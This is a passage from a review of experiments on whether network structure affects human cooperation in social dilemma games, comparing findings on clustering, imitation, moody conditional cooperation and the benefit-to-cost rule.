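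According to *Coordination on Networks*, games lasted 80 rounds on average, and players knew how many neighbours they had and that their neighbours would stay the same. Choi and colleagues give the payoffs as T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. This is a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 1 point so that a neighbour gains 4, with 1 point added to every payoff.

Cooperation was hard to reach on all three networks. Choi and colleagues report that only 20 to 30 per cent of players cooperated by the last rounds. Average cooperation was lower on the small-world network than on the circle or the random network.

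Cassar also tested whether clustering and path length could predict individual choices. Both had a significant effect in the main statistical model, with people cooperating less where clustering was higher and more where paths were longer. The two effects opposed each other on the circle, which had the highest clustering and the longest paths, and on the random network, which had the lowest clustering and the shortest paths. On the small-world network, both effects reduced cooperation, because it kept much of the circle's clustering but had shorter paths.

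Cassar suggests that people move towards equilibrium fastest on the small-world network, and in a prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is defection. Cassar also had people play a coordination game on the same three networks. Both players in this game do best if both choose the riskier of two options, and neither then gains by switching. The small-world network did best in this game. Kosfeld reports from an earlier draft that players on it almost always settled on the better outcome, and did so fastest, while players on the other networks reached it somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time. A network that speeds up learning could plausibly raise efficiency in the coordination game and lower cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

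The evidence for this interpretation is thin because there were only three kinds of network, and a constant and two coefficients can fit almost any three averages. A different pair of network features might have fitted as well. One alternative is the variation in how many neighbours people had, which distinguishes the small-world and random networks from the circle.

Suri and Watts raise the more basic question of whether cooperation differed between the networks at all. Cassar tested for a difference using choices accumulated over all 80 rounds. One game produces 18 × 80 = 1,440 choices, and the 11 games that Suri and Watts count produce almost 16,000. But people in a game respond to one another, and a group that starts out cooperative tends to stay more cooperative than others, as Cassar also noted. The choices are therefore far from independent, and a test that treats them as independent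 can make a chance difference between a few groups appear highly significant.

There is little information when each game counts as one observation. Suppose two networks have three games each, and every game on the first has less cooperation than every game on the second. If the networks had no effect, this would still happen by chance one time in 20, and a complete separation in either direction would happen one time in ten. Because no result could be more extreme, a two-sided rank test with three games per network cannot reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

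Suri and Watts also point out that the gap between networks was about as large in the first 20 rounds as it was at the end or on average over the whole game. They conclude that chance differences in how the groups started explain essentially all of the gap. The network's structure cannot affect starting levels of cooperation, since people take their places on the network before anyone has made a choice.

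Strictly, that reasoning holds only for the first round. By round 20, players have responded to their neighbours 19 times, nearly twice the number of rounds in a whole game of Suri and Watts's own experiment. A network that changed behaviour quickly and then kept it steady would also produce a gap of constant size, and Cassar attributes this kind of speed to the small-world network. First-round choices would distinguish between the two explanations better than an average over 20 rounds.

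Suri and Watts's remaining criticism concerns the effects of clustering and path length. These were only marginally significant, and they disappeared when Cassar's statistical model controlled for how much people had cooperated in the previous experiment or which session they attended. With so few sessions, these controls leave little variation for the network to explain, so the effects may not be zero, but they can't be distinguished from differences between groups of people. Suri and Watts reasonably conclude that Cassar's results are "probably consistent" with no difference.

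Cassar's study has also been misreported. Suri and Watts write in their introduction that Cassar found more cooperation on small-world networks than on random ones, but they give the correct direction when they discuss the data. Choi and colleagues report some evidence of higher cooperation on the small-world network. Both statements reverse the finding. The confusion may come from the coordination game, where the small-world network did do better.

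Gallo and colleagues say Cassar's study found no significant difference in cooperation and used networks of eight players, rather than the actual 18. Edoardo Gallo also co-wrote the survey by Choi and colleagues, which says that a set of coordination experiments, including Cassar's, used at most eight players. The wrong network size matters little for the argument, but reporting the effects in the wrong direction could lead a reader to take Cassar's study as support for the idea that clustering and short paths help people cooperate, when the estimated effects were the reverse.

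### From separate cliques to a random network

Suri and Watts avoided some of these problems by giving every player exactly five neighbours on all five of their networks. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Since 24 people had to play at the same time, Suri and Watts built a panel of 152 experienced players, told them the evening before when games would take place, and held early arrivals in a virtual waiting room.

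The game lasted ten rounds, and in each round players had 10 points to keep or contribute. Each point contributed gave 0.4 points to the contributor and to each of the five neighbours, so the contributor lost 0.6 points and the neighbourhood as a whole gained 1.4. If a player failed to choose in time, the software repeated their previous contribution. Suri and Watts discarded any game in which the software had made more than 10 per cent of the contributions.

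The researchers first checked whether online players behave like people in a laboratory. In 24 preliminary games, groups of four played a standard public goods game with the same return of 0.4, and their contributions closely matched those in an earlier laboratory study. In another 16 games, halving the payment per point made little difference.

The main comparison used 23 games with human players only.

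| Network | Clustering | Games with people only |
|---|---|---|
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 4 |
| Paired cliques | 0.80 | 3 |
| Ring of near-cliques | 0.60 | 8 |
| Small-world | 0.41 | 4 |
| Random regular | 0.09 | 4 |

Contributions declined over the ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks. For each round, Suri and Watts ranked the contributions from all the networks together and tested whether some networks ranked consistently higher (a Kruskal–Wallis test). The smallest of the ten P values was 0.17, in round 8. If the networks had no effect, differences at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Networks that started higher tended to stay higher, and the differences shrank when Suri and Watts shifted the contribution curves to a common starting point.

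Clustering could make groups differ more from one another without changing the average contribution. Suri and Watts checked for this by following the same four sets of six positions across all five networks. Each set forms a clique in the first network, while in the random network two people in the same set are no more likely to be neighbours than any other two. The distribution of the sets' average contributions was similar on every network, and so was the distribution of individual contributions. The experiment therefore gives no sign that clustering made groups differ noticeably more.

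Contributions were exceptionally high in two games on the ring of near-cliques, and unusually many people contributed everything in one game on the paired cliques. All three games were on fairly clustered networks, where mutual reinforcement could produce such results, but three games are too few to establish a pattern. Suri and Watts ran extra games on the ring because the two unusual ones had made its average so uncertain. The other networks had only three or four games each, so a moderate effect of structure could also have gone unnoticed.

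The result bears most directly on the idea that clustering helps conditional cooperators. It provides little evidence about models in which people copy high earners, because players saw their neighbours' contributions but not their neighbours' earnings. Outside the cliques, players could not work out those earnings either, because they depended partly on people the player could not see. The benefit-to-cost rule predicts no difference among the three connected networks, since they have the same size and degree.

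Surprisingly, Suri and Watts found that cliques were neither the best nor the worst network for cooperation. Imitation models predict that they are the worst, while repeated-game reasoning and Kirchkamp and Nagel's early results suggest that they are the best. The length of the games may explain part of the contrast with Kirchkamp and Nagel, whose players had 80 rounds to learn that cooperation paid off in a closed group. Suri and Watts's players had ten, and were told so in the instructions. In a game with a known end, the threat to stop cooperating loses force as the last round approaches, which weakens the advantage of a clique.

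### Putting computer players on the network

Suri and Watts may have found no difference, contrary to the theory, because people did not respond to their neighbours' contributions at all. To test this, they ran another 30 games in which a computer played four of the 24 positions. These "seeds" contributed all 10 points in every round in 13 games and nothing in the other 17. The instructions did not mention that a neighbour might be a computer.

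Suri and Watts placed the seeds so that each of the 20 people had exactly one as a neighbour. This was impossible in their random network, where two people had two seeds as neighbours and two had none. The seeds' contributions never changed, so any difference between the two kinds of game had to come from people responding to the seeds. Such a difference is stronger evidence than a correlation between neighbours' contributions, which could arise because each was responding to the other.

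Contributions on every network were higher with generous seeds than with selfish ones. The players were conditional cooperators, and one generous or selfish neighbour out of five was enough to shift the average contribution.

Clustering mattered little, judging by the size of the response to the generous seeds. Suri and Watts calculated how much more the 20 people contributed in total for each extra point the seeds gave, compared with people in games without seeds. Dividing this by five, the number of people per seed, gives the average increase per person.

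| Network | Clustering | Extra points from people per extra seed point | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| Paired cliques | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| Ring of near-cliques | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.28 |
| Small-world | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Random regular | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The cliques and the random network gave almost the same result, although the random network has less than a tenth as many triangles of mutual neighbours. The highest and lowest values came from networks with intermediate numbers of triangles. Suri and Watts infer that the neighbours of a seed did little to reinforce one another's contributions, whether or not they were linked.

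That inference goes further than the design allows. Suppose people raise their contribution by β points when their neighbours' average rises by one point. Everyone has one seed and four other people as neighbours, and those four people are in exactly the same position. If x is the increase per person for each extra point from the seed, then once contributions settle,

$$x = \beta\,\frac{1 + 4x}{5}$$

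With x = 0.2, β is about 0.56, so people match a little over half of any change in their neighbours' average. The four human neighbours reinforce one another, since the increase would be only 0.11 if they did not respond. But clustering does not appear in the equation, so a proportional response would produce the similar results seen across networks. These results count against the idea that links among a player's neighbours have an additional effect, such as pushing a group past a tipping point.

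Suri and Watts did find that neighbours contributed more similar amounts than people who were not neighbours. Sharing a seed as a common neighbour also made two people's contributions more similar. Triangles thus increased agreement, but people agreed on low contributions next to a selfish seed as readily as on high ones next to a generous seed.

Suri and Watts use this to explain the main result. They argue that clustering reinforces low contributions as well as high ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancel over many groups. This explanation fits the averages well but fits the similar spread of group contributions less easily, because stronger agreement within cliques should make cliques differ more from one another. The extra agreement was probably real but too weak to show up as larger differences between groups of six within ten rounds.

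### Why cooperation did not spread

The network could also affect cooperation through contagion, the spread of cooperation from one neighbour to the next. The first set of games with seeds could not test this, because everyone had a seed next to them. Suri and Watts ran 20 more games with the four generous seeds placed in two adjacent pairs. Some people had two seeds as neighbours, while others had none, so the seeds could influence them only through someone in between. This arrangement was impossible in the separate cliques, so they left that network out.

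Generosity did not measurably spread beyond the seeds' direct neighbours. People two steps from the seeds contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in the games without seeds, whereas contagion should have raised their contributions.

People with two generous seeds also behaved unexpectedly, contributing more than people with no seed but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that people don't want to contribute when others give nothing, but are more tempted to take advantage of their neighbours when several of them always give everything. If so, conditional cooperation has a limit, and clusters of very generous players partly undermine themselves by tempting others to free-ride. This would be a problem for any theory in which cooperation spreads outward from a solid cluster.

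These comparisons involve games from different weeks, so a general decline in generosity among the panel could have produced the same pattern. Suri and Watts checked this by running more games without seeds at the end, and found that contributions had, if anything, risen slightly. People who had played as many as 40 games contributed about as much on average as newcomers, and those who returned most often had not been unusually cooperative or selfish.

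Indirect influence may have been present but too small to measure. With the response estimated above, a seed who gives 5 points more than usual should raise a neighbour's contribution by about 0.56 points, before any feedback. Someone two steps away should then give about 0.06 points more for each neighbour they share with the seed. Even four shared neighbours would add only a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily go undetected in 20 games. The experiment rules out strong chains of influence. Weak ones could not make much difference to average cooperation, because the response shrinks to about a tenth at each link and almost vanishes after two steps, whatever the path length of the network.

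This conflicts with James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis's 2010 claim that cooperation spreads up to three steps from person to person. Suri and Watts attribute the disagreement to different definitions of a step. Fowler and Christakis reanalysed an experiment in which people joined a new group of four each round. Someone who met a generous person in one round contributed more to their next group, whose members then contributed more in the round after that. Part of the chain is therefore one person's behaviour persisting over time. On a fixed network, people keep the same neighbours, and generosity has to pass through an intermediary who is also responding to several other neighbours in the same round. In Suri and Watts's experiments, groups that started with high contributions tended to keep them high, but this persistence did not spread generosity further along the network.

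These findings suggest spreading generous players, or seeds, across the network. Suri and Watts point out that placing seeds together wastes some of their influence, because a second seed does not increase a shared neighbour's contributions and may reduce them. When each person had only one seed nearby, the extra contributions from people roughly matched or exceeded the extra cost of the seeds on every network except the small-world one.

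Suri and Watts suggest that contagion fails in social dilemmas because neighbours' choices depend only weakly on each other. In a coordination game, a player who doesn't follow a neighbour's change of choice loses money, and if they do follow, the next neighbour faces the same pressure. In a social dilemma, a player whose neighbour becomes more generous can keep the extra points without losing anything, so whether they pass any on depends on their wish to reciprocate.

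Experiments on coordination games partly support this account. Kosfeld describes one by Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser in which everyone had four neighbours, either on a circle or on a lattice. Players on the lattice were more likely to settle on the safer but less profitable option, even though all the players received the same instructions and did not know which network they were on. But Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer compared a circle of eight people with a complete network of eight and found that structure had no significant effect.

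## The view that structure drops out because people respond to choices, not payoffs

Suri and Watts did not show players what their neighbours earned, so players could not copy high earners. Three experiments on lattices and scale-free networks did show earnings, which makes them a more direct test of the imitation models. In all three, cooperation ended up about as low with fixed neighbours as with neighbours who changed every round. In the largest, it was also the same on a lattice as on a scale-free network. The researchers who ran the two larger experiments concluded that people respond to what their neighbours choose and ignore what they earn. If they are right, a cluster of cooperators may earn a lot without anyone copying it, so the network cannot help cooperation in the way the models predict.

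### Frequent switching on small lattices

Imitation models give very different results under different update rules, so in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the rule that people use. They divided 400 biology students from three German universities into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with wrapped edges, so everyone had four neighbours. The payoffs were T = 40 cents, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0, so cooperating meant giving up 10 cents per neighbour to give that neighbour 30. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, which served as a control, everyone moved to a random position each round.

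Cooperation started at 70.0 per cent in the fixed groups and 70.6 per cent in the shuffled ones, then fell at a similar pace in both. The two differed significantly only in round 4, and that difference was no longer significant after Traulsen and colleagues corrected for testing so many rounds.

Traulsen and colleagues compared 5,760 choices in the fixed groups with the imitate-the-best rule from Nowak and May's model. At the start, 38 per cent of choices broke the rule. This share shrank by about 4 per cent a round, which brings it to roughly 15 per cent by the end. With only two options, half of all random choices match the rule by chance, so the share of random choices would be twice the share that broke the rule, or 76 per cent at first and about 30 per cent in the last round. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who chose at random that often and otherwise imitated the best. Cooperation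 declined much as it had in the experiment, and fixing the simulated players' neighbours made almost no difference.

So much switching breaks up clusters. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated still defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time. Even if all five people in such a group had only cooperators around them, the chance that all five would cooperate again is 0.72⁵, or about 19 per cent. Only 45 of the 5,760 choices were made by cooperators with four cooperating neighbours. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched almost as often, 25 per cent of the time. Traulsen and colleagues treat these switches as random exploration, similar to mutation in biology. They also note that a player among cooperators may defect on purpose, to profit before somebody else does.

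*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data to compare the two treatments in more detail and found no significant difference in how often individuals cooperated, how much they earned, or how they changed their choices. Median earnings were €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with shuffled ones. This is the cleanest comparison of fixed and shuffled neighbours among the lattice experiments, because nobody played in both treatments.

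A 4 × 4 lattice leaves little room for clusters, since a player and four neighbours make up almost a third of the group. The reanalysis therefore also simulated much larger lattices, using three update rules fitted to the data. None of the rules produced more cooperation when neighbours were fixed. Fixed neighbours increased cooperation only when Grujić and colleagues removed all random choices from the imitate-the-best rule.

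### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, stayed closer to Nowak and May's model. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. The payoffs were T = 10 cents, R = 7 and P = S = 0. Everyone played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with shuffled neighbours, then 58 with fixed neighbours again, in new positions.

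More than half of the players cooperated at first, but cooperation fell for about 25 rounds and then levelled off. It stayed at around 20 per cent while neighbours were shuffled. When neighbours were fixed again, it started at 32 per cent, apparently because fixed neighbours encouraged people to try cooperating, but it soon fell back.

In simulations of imitate-the-best with the experiment's payoffs and lattice size, either cooperation died out or almost everyone cooperated, depending on the starting positions. Cooperation never settled at the level seen in the experiment.

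Players chose the same action as the highest earner nearby more than 70 per cent of the time. To find out how often this would happen by chance, Grujić and colleagues kept each person's sequence of choices but moved people to random positions on the lattice, and repeated this 1,000 times. Sánchez's *There is no such thing as network reciprocity* reports that apparent imitation was 71.49 per cent in the first fixed part, against 71.45 per cent by chance, and 76.87 per cent in the second, against 76.78 per cent by chance. Nobody reported in the questionnaires copying their most successful neighbour.

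A player's next choice depended on both how many neighbours had cooperated and what the player had just done. People who had cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last part, their chance of cooperating again was above 50 per cent if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. People who had defected seldom cooperated next, and were slightly less likely to do so when many neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues named this pattern moody conditional cooperation, because a player's response depends on whether they are in a cooperative "mood".

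Part of the pattern can be explained without moods, because some people cooperate more than others. Those who have just cooperated tend to be more cooperative people, so they would cooperate more in the next round even if nobody's last choice affected their next one. But this doesn't explain why people respond positively to their neighbours' cooperation after cooperating themselves, and negatively or not at all after defecting. The general decline in cooperation doesn't explain it either, because moving people to random positions preserved the decline but removed any relationship with the neighbours' choices.

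People may instead have cooperated until their neighbours disappointed them and then defected for good, in which case the moody pattern would come only from the early rounds. But Grujić and colleagues compared the first 20 rounds with the last 20 and found that people who had just cooperated responded to their neighbours in much the same way in both.

Not every player fitted the pattern. Grujić and colleagues sorted the players into five types, using "mostly" for those who made the same choice more than two-thirds of the time, whatever their neighbours did.

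| Type of player | First fixed part | Shuffled part | Second fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

The few steady cooperators could not form large clusters. In the second fixed part, the nine people who always or mostly cooperated had an average of 1.3 neighbours who did the same, compared with the 0.4 expected by chance. Network reciprocity needs this kind of grouping, but nine people are too few to show that it happens regularly.

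### A lattice and a scale-free network

The imitation models had predicted the most cooperation on scale-free networks, which neither experiment used. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested one with 1,229 students in their last year at 42 Spanish high schools. They assigned 625 students to a 25 × 25 lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 to a scale-free network, where they had 2 to 16. The payoffs were again 10, 7, 0 and 0. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 control rounds with shuffled neighbours.

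Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks. It began at around 60 per cent, fell quickly to around 40 per cent and then slowly to around 30 per cent. It was slightly lower on the lattice, where it had also started slightly lower. In the shuffled part it was low from the first round.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also report that the distribution of individual cooperation rates was statistically indistinguishable between the networks, but their test is weak evidence for this. The largest gap was 0.107 and the P value was 0.995, which together correspond to samples of 28 observations. They therefore seem to have compared the heights of the bars in two histograms, not the 1,229 people. The two cooperation curves are more convincing, although they come from only one network of each kind.

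The moody pattern appeared on both networks. The table gives the chance of cooperating in the next round, estimated from straight-line fits to the data.

| Network and last choice | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, after cooperating | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, after defecting | 35% | 20% |
| Scale-free, after cooperating | 48% | 60% |
| Scale-free, after defecting | 31% | 28% |

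Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant overall trend in cooperation as the number of neighbours rose. Cooperation may have fallen slightly between two and four neighbours, mainly in the shuffled part. There is little evidence about hubs because the network had so few. The formula that set the number of neighbours implies that more than half of the 604 players had only two, and that fewer than 20 had ten or more.

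The experiment also removed the advantage in total earnings that hubs have in many models, because the students saw each neighbour's earnings adjusted for how many neighbours that person had. The result is good evidence that a scale-free network does not raise cooperation when people can compare only average earnings, but people might still copy a hub if they could see its total earnings.

### How the shape of the network drops out

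People who ignore their neighbours' earnings have no reason to copy a successful cluster of cooperators, so its success doesn't make it grow. They may still respond to their neighbours' choices, which could in principle make cooperators cluster. But under the moody rule, only recent cooperators respond positively to their neighbours' cooperation, while recent defectors, who are the majority, respond slightly negatively. These responses largely cancel out, so neighbours end up hardly more alike than people who aren't linked, and who is linked to whom makes little difference.

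The size of the effect can be calculated. Based on the Madrid experiment, the chance of cooperating is 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating and 0.15 − 0.10x after defecting, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. Suppose that everyone follows this rule and has the same number of neighbours. If a share c of players cooperates in one round, the expected share in the next is

$$c' = 0.15 + 0.13c + 0.72\,[\,c^2 + c(1-c)A\,]$$

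Here A is assortment, the only part of the equation that depends on who is linked to whom. With no assortment, cooperation settles at 21 per cent. An assortment of 0.1 would raise this to 23 per cent. Even an assortment of one-third, the value the weak-selection imitation model gives with four neighbours, would raise it only to 31 per cent.

The moody rule also creates very little assortment. When 21 per cent of players cooperate, the average player's chance of cooperating is only about 5 percentage points higher if all neighbours cooperated than if none did. With eight neighbours, each one changes it by less than a percentage point. When Grujić and colleagues reanalysed the data from the German students, they likewise found that the number of cooperating neighbours had no significant effect on a player's next choice unless they also took the player's own last choice into account.

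People responded more strongly to their neighbours in Suri and Watts's experiment, but if that response was proportional, the arrangement of links would not have affected average cooperation there either.

Before the large experiment, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had simulated the moody rule with 10,000 players. They mixed moody conditional cooperators with players who mostly cooperated or mostly defected, and varied the proportions. The average level of cooperation depended on the mix of types but was the same on a lattice, on a random network, on a scale-free network and in a population with no network. The network affected how earnings were distributed and, slightly, how quickly cooperation settled.

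The experiment with 1,229 students confirmed this prediction. The simulations did not predict the slow decline in cooperation after the first sharp drop, because each simulated player kept the same type throughout. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that some moody conditional cooperators gradually became defectors, and the number of people who rarely cooperated did grow over time.

The simulations cannot show what would happen with different payoffs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs enter their model only through the fitted numbers, and that they had no way of knowing how those numbers would change. If cooperating became much more rewarding, people might respond to their neighbours differently. The network matters little if people follow the measured rule, but the Madrid and high-school experiments measured that rule with the same relative payoffs.

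### Whether people ignore what others earn

The high-school experiment supports the claim that people ignore their neighbours' earnings. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared the highest earnings per link among the cooperators in a player's neighbourhood with the highest among the defectors. The difference did not predict what the player did next.

The German data appear to contradict this. Traulsen and colleagues compared each player with the highest-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. Players were more likely to switch when that neighbour had earned more. In their simplest fitted model, the chance of switching is 50 per cent when the two earned the same and 77 per cent when the neighbour earned a euro more. In the reanalysis, players also imitated the highest earner slightly more often than chance would produce, and the difference was statistically significant.

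However, people who follow the moody rule would show much the same pattern without comparing earnings. In that experiment, a cooperator earned 30 cents for each cooperating neighbour, and on each of the four links a defector earned 10 cents more than a cooperator would have. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little, so the best-paid defector nearby is probably far ahead. This is also when moody cooperators are most likely to defect. A defector with many cooperating neighbours earns a lot and is likely to be well ahead of the cooperators nearby, and this is when moody defectors are least likely to switch to cooperating.

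Conversely, people who do compare earnings could look like moody conditional cooperators, so the experimenter has to change what players can see. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports an experiment in which groups of 16 people each played for 50 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice. Some groups saw only their neighbours' choices, and others also saw their neighbours' earnings. The paper reports that people who saw earnings did imitate their more successful neighbours, and that the effect was stronger when the difference in earnings was larger.

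This is strong evidence against the claim that people always ignore others' payoffs, but imitation does not necessarily make networks good for cooperation. In the German experiment, the highest earner in a neighbourhood was almost always a defector, so people who copied the highest earner would mostly have defected. Imitation helps only once cooperators have formed clusters that out-earn nearby defectors, and frequent switching kept such clusters from forming. Structure can therefore be irrelevant even when people sometimes imitate, as long as they also switch often for other reasons.

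Players switched less often over time, so clusters might form in a longer game. The Madrid and high-school experiments had about twice as many rounds, and cooperation did not recover in either. But by then few cooperators were left to form a cluster, so these games don't show what would have happened if players had switched less at the start.

### The order of the treatments

In both larger experiments, the same people played the shuffled control after a fixed part. Grujić and colleagues point out in their reanalysis that this makes the two parts harder to compare. The students in the high-school experiment had already seen cooperation fall from 60 to 30 per cent when the shuffling began. Their low starting level in the control more likely reflects that experience than the loss of fixed neighbours, since the German students, who were all new to the game, started at about 70 per cent in both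 treatments.

The order of the conditions could also hide a benefit of fixed neighbours. New players might have cooperated less with shuffled neighbours than these experienced players did, though they might also have cooperated more. The Madrid experiment partly addresses this problem because its players returned to fixed neighbours after the shuffling. Cooperation rose when they did, so people still reacted to having fixed neighbours, but the increase soon disappeared.

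The order of the two parts matters less when comparing the lattice with the scale-free network, because each student played on only one network and both groups played the parts in the same order. The high-school experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that these two shapes produce similar cooperation than for the claim that fixed neighbours make no difference.

The shuffled treatments also give conflicting evidence about why people behave moodily. In Madrid, shuffling changed the pattern, and people who had just cooperated became less likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues concluded that the pattern with fixed neighbours comes from reciprocity, which is pointless when the people who helped or exploited a player are no longer that player's neighbours. But the reanalysis of the German data found the same moody pattern in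 both treatments. Players in the shuffled groups faced different people each round and did not know what those people had done before, so reciprocity towards particular neighbours cannot be the only source of the pattern. The two results may differ because the Madrid players had more experience when their shuffling began.

### A rule people follow or a result of learning

People may instead be learning from their own earnings. In reinforcement learning, players repeat a choice if it paid at least as much as they hoped for, and otherwise become more likely to change it. Suppose a defector earns 10 points from each neighbour who cooperates, a cooperator earns 7, and both earn nothing from neighbours who defect. A player who hopes for an average of 3 points per neighbour is satisfied with cooperating if at least 43 per cent of neighbours cooperate, and with defecting if at least 30 per cent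 do. Cooperators are then more likely to keep cooperating when many neighbours cooperate, and defectors are more likely to keep defecting. This is the moody pattern, but players need to know only their own choices and earnings to produce it.

Horita and colleagues tested this explanation in experiments where 100 people played for 20 rounds in groups of four, which either stayed together or had new members each round. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) reports that a learning model with no information about other players' choices fitted the data roughly as well as the moody rule did, especially when the groups kept changing.

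Realpe-Gómez and colleagues are not convinced that this explains behaviour among people who interact repeatedly. They argue that such people also respond to what they expect from one another, and that Horita and colleagues may have lost information about changes over time by pooling all groups and rounds. They also point out that players can work out their neighbours' choices from their own earnings, so a good fit doesn't show that players ignored those choices. They suggest an experiment in which earnings do not reveal neighbours' choices.

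In their own model, people learn and also want to follow social norms. The model reproduces the decline in cooperation among the 625 students, from 60 to about 35 per cent, and the differences between individuals. But they built it on the assumption that the network has no effect, so its fit to the data is not further evidence that structure is irrelevant.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked what kind of learning could sustain moody conditional cooperation. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players a different version of the moody rule and let them adjust it over time. The players interacted on a lattice, a scale-free network, or a random network that changed every round.

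When players copied the rules of higher earners, the final level of cooperation usually depended on the network, and different versions of the rule survived in different runs. When players adjusted their rules towards whatever would have earned most against their neighbours' last choices, everyone ended up defecting. Only reinforcement learning produced a stable moody rule similar to the one in the experiments, with about 30 per cent cooperation on all three networks. In further simulations, Cimini and Sánchez found that this result also held under small random changes to the rules.

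The result holds if players hope to earn something between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, or if their hopes adjust to what they have earned. If players are satisfied with less than the payoff for mutual defection, cooperation dies out when partners keep changing but can survive on a fixed network. Cimini and Sánchez reasonably regard such low hopes as implausible, but the exception shows that learning from one's own earnings does not always make the network irrelevant.

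The moody pattern is well established. Cimini and Sánchez count at least five experiments that found it, including one at a fair in Barcelona with people aged 17 to 87. Its cause is less certain, and the effect of changing the payoffs depends on that cause. The fitted moody rule gives no prediction for other payoffs, but reinforcement learning does. Suppose that R rises from 7 to 14 and T from 10 to 17, so that defecting against a cooperator still gains 3 points, and that the player still hopes for 3. A cooperator now needs only 21 per cent of neighbours to cooperate to be satisfied, and a defector needs 18 per cent. The gap shrinks from 13 percentage points to less than 4, so cooperators are much less likely to be the only ones who want to change. People who ignore their neighbours' earnings may therefore still cooperate more when cooperation pays better, because they notice their own earnings.

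## The view that structure matters when the benefits of cooperation are large

Most of the experiments described so far used a single set of payoffs, so they could not show whether a network helps when the benefits of cooperation are large enough. Rand and colleagues varied both the payoffs and the number of neighbours to test whether the benefit-to-cost rule, which comes from models of imitation, also holds for people. Under this rule, cooperation should last on a fixed network if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is greater than the number of neighbours k, and decline otherwise. The first test took place in a laboratory at Yale, and a larger one followed online.

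In both experiments, players sat on a ring with the same number of neighbours on each side and started with 100 points. Cooperators gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60. After each round, players saw every neighbour's choice and total earnings, so unlike Suri and Watts's players, they could copy high earners.

### Fifty rounds on small rings

The laboratory experiment tested a case that easily satisfies the rule. Everyone had two neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 6, while a ring of eight needs a ratio of only 3, even with the correction for small networks. Rand and colleagues recruited 109 students for 13 sessions of about eight people and 50 rounds each. Players kept their positions in seven sessions, and the software reshuffled them before each round in the other six. The two treatments alternated over two days, so neither had more favourable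 days or times.

Cooperation began at similar levels in both conditions. It showed no significant trend over the 50 rounds with fixed neighbours (P = 0.290) but fell with shuffled neighbours, and the difference between the trends was significant (P = 0.030). In the second half of the game, people with fixed neighbours cooperated significantly more (P = 0.039). Estimates from the fitted model for a session of average size are about 76 per cent cooperation in those rounds with fixed neighbours and 58 per cent with shuffled ones.

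Players in the same session influence one another, which was the problem with Cassar's analysis. Rand and colleagues therefore also counted each session as a single observation. The difference in the second half remained significant (P = 0.032), and there was no significant difference in the first round (P = 0.38). They left out two other shuffled sessions because they had run no fixed sessions on the same day. Including those two sessions would have strengthened the result.

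The shuffled groups still cooperated a good deal, perhaps partly because the groups were small. In a ring of eight, a player keeps at least one of their two neighbours after a random reshuffle just over half the time. If players could recognise each other, these repeated pairings would have made the shuffled treatment more like the fixed one, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of keeping neighbours.

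### Nine combinations of payoff and neighbours

In the online experiment, Rand and colleagues varied the ratio and the number of neighbours separately, setting each to 2, 4 or 6. They recruited 1,163 people through Mechanical Turk and ran four sessions of each of the nine combinations, with about 24 people per session. Players did not know that the game would last 15 rounds, so they could not plan to defect in the last one.

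In this game, the rule b/c > k means that the benefit from one cooperating neighbour is larger than the whole cost of cooperating. The table shows what a cooperator earns in a round when exactly one neighbour cooperates, with the three combinations that satisfy the rule in bold.

| Neighbours | Cost of cooperating | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | **+20** | **+40** |
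| 4 | 40 | −20 | 0 | **+20** |
| 6 | 60 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

Rand and colleagues also ran four sessions with shuffled neighbours for each of the three combinations in bold. Their fitted models give the following levels of cooperation for a session of average size.

| Treatment | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, b/c > k | 65% | 53% |
| Fixed neighbours, b/c ≤ k | 61% | 36% |
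| Shuffled neighbours, b/c > k | 61% | 42% |

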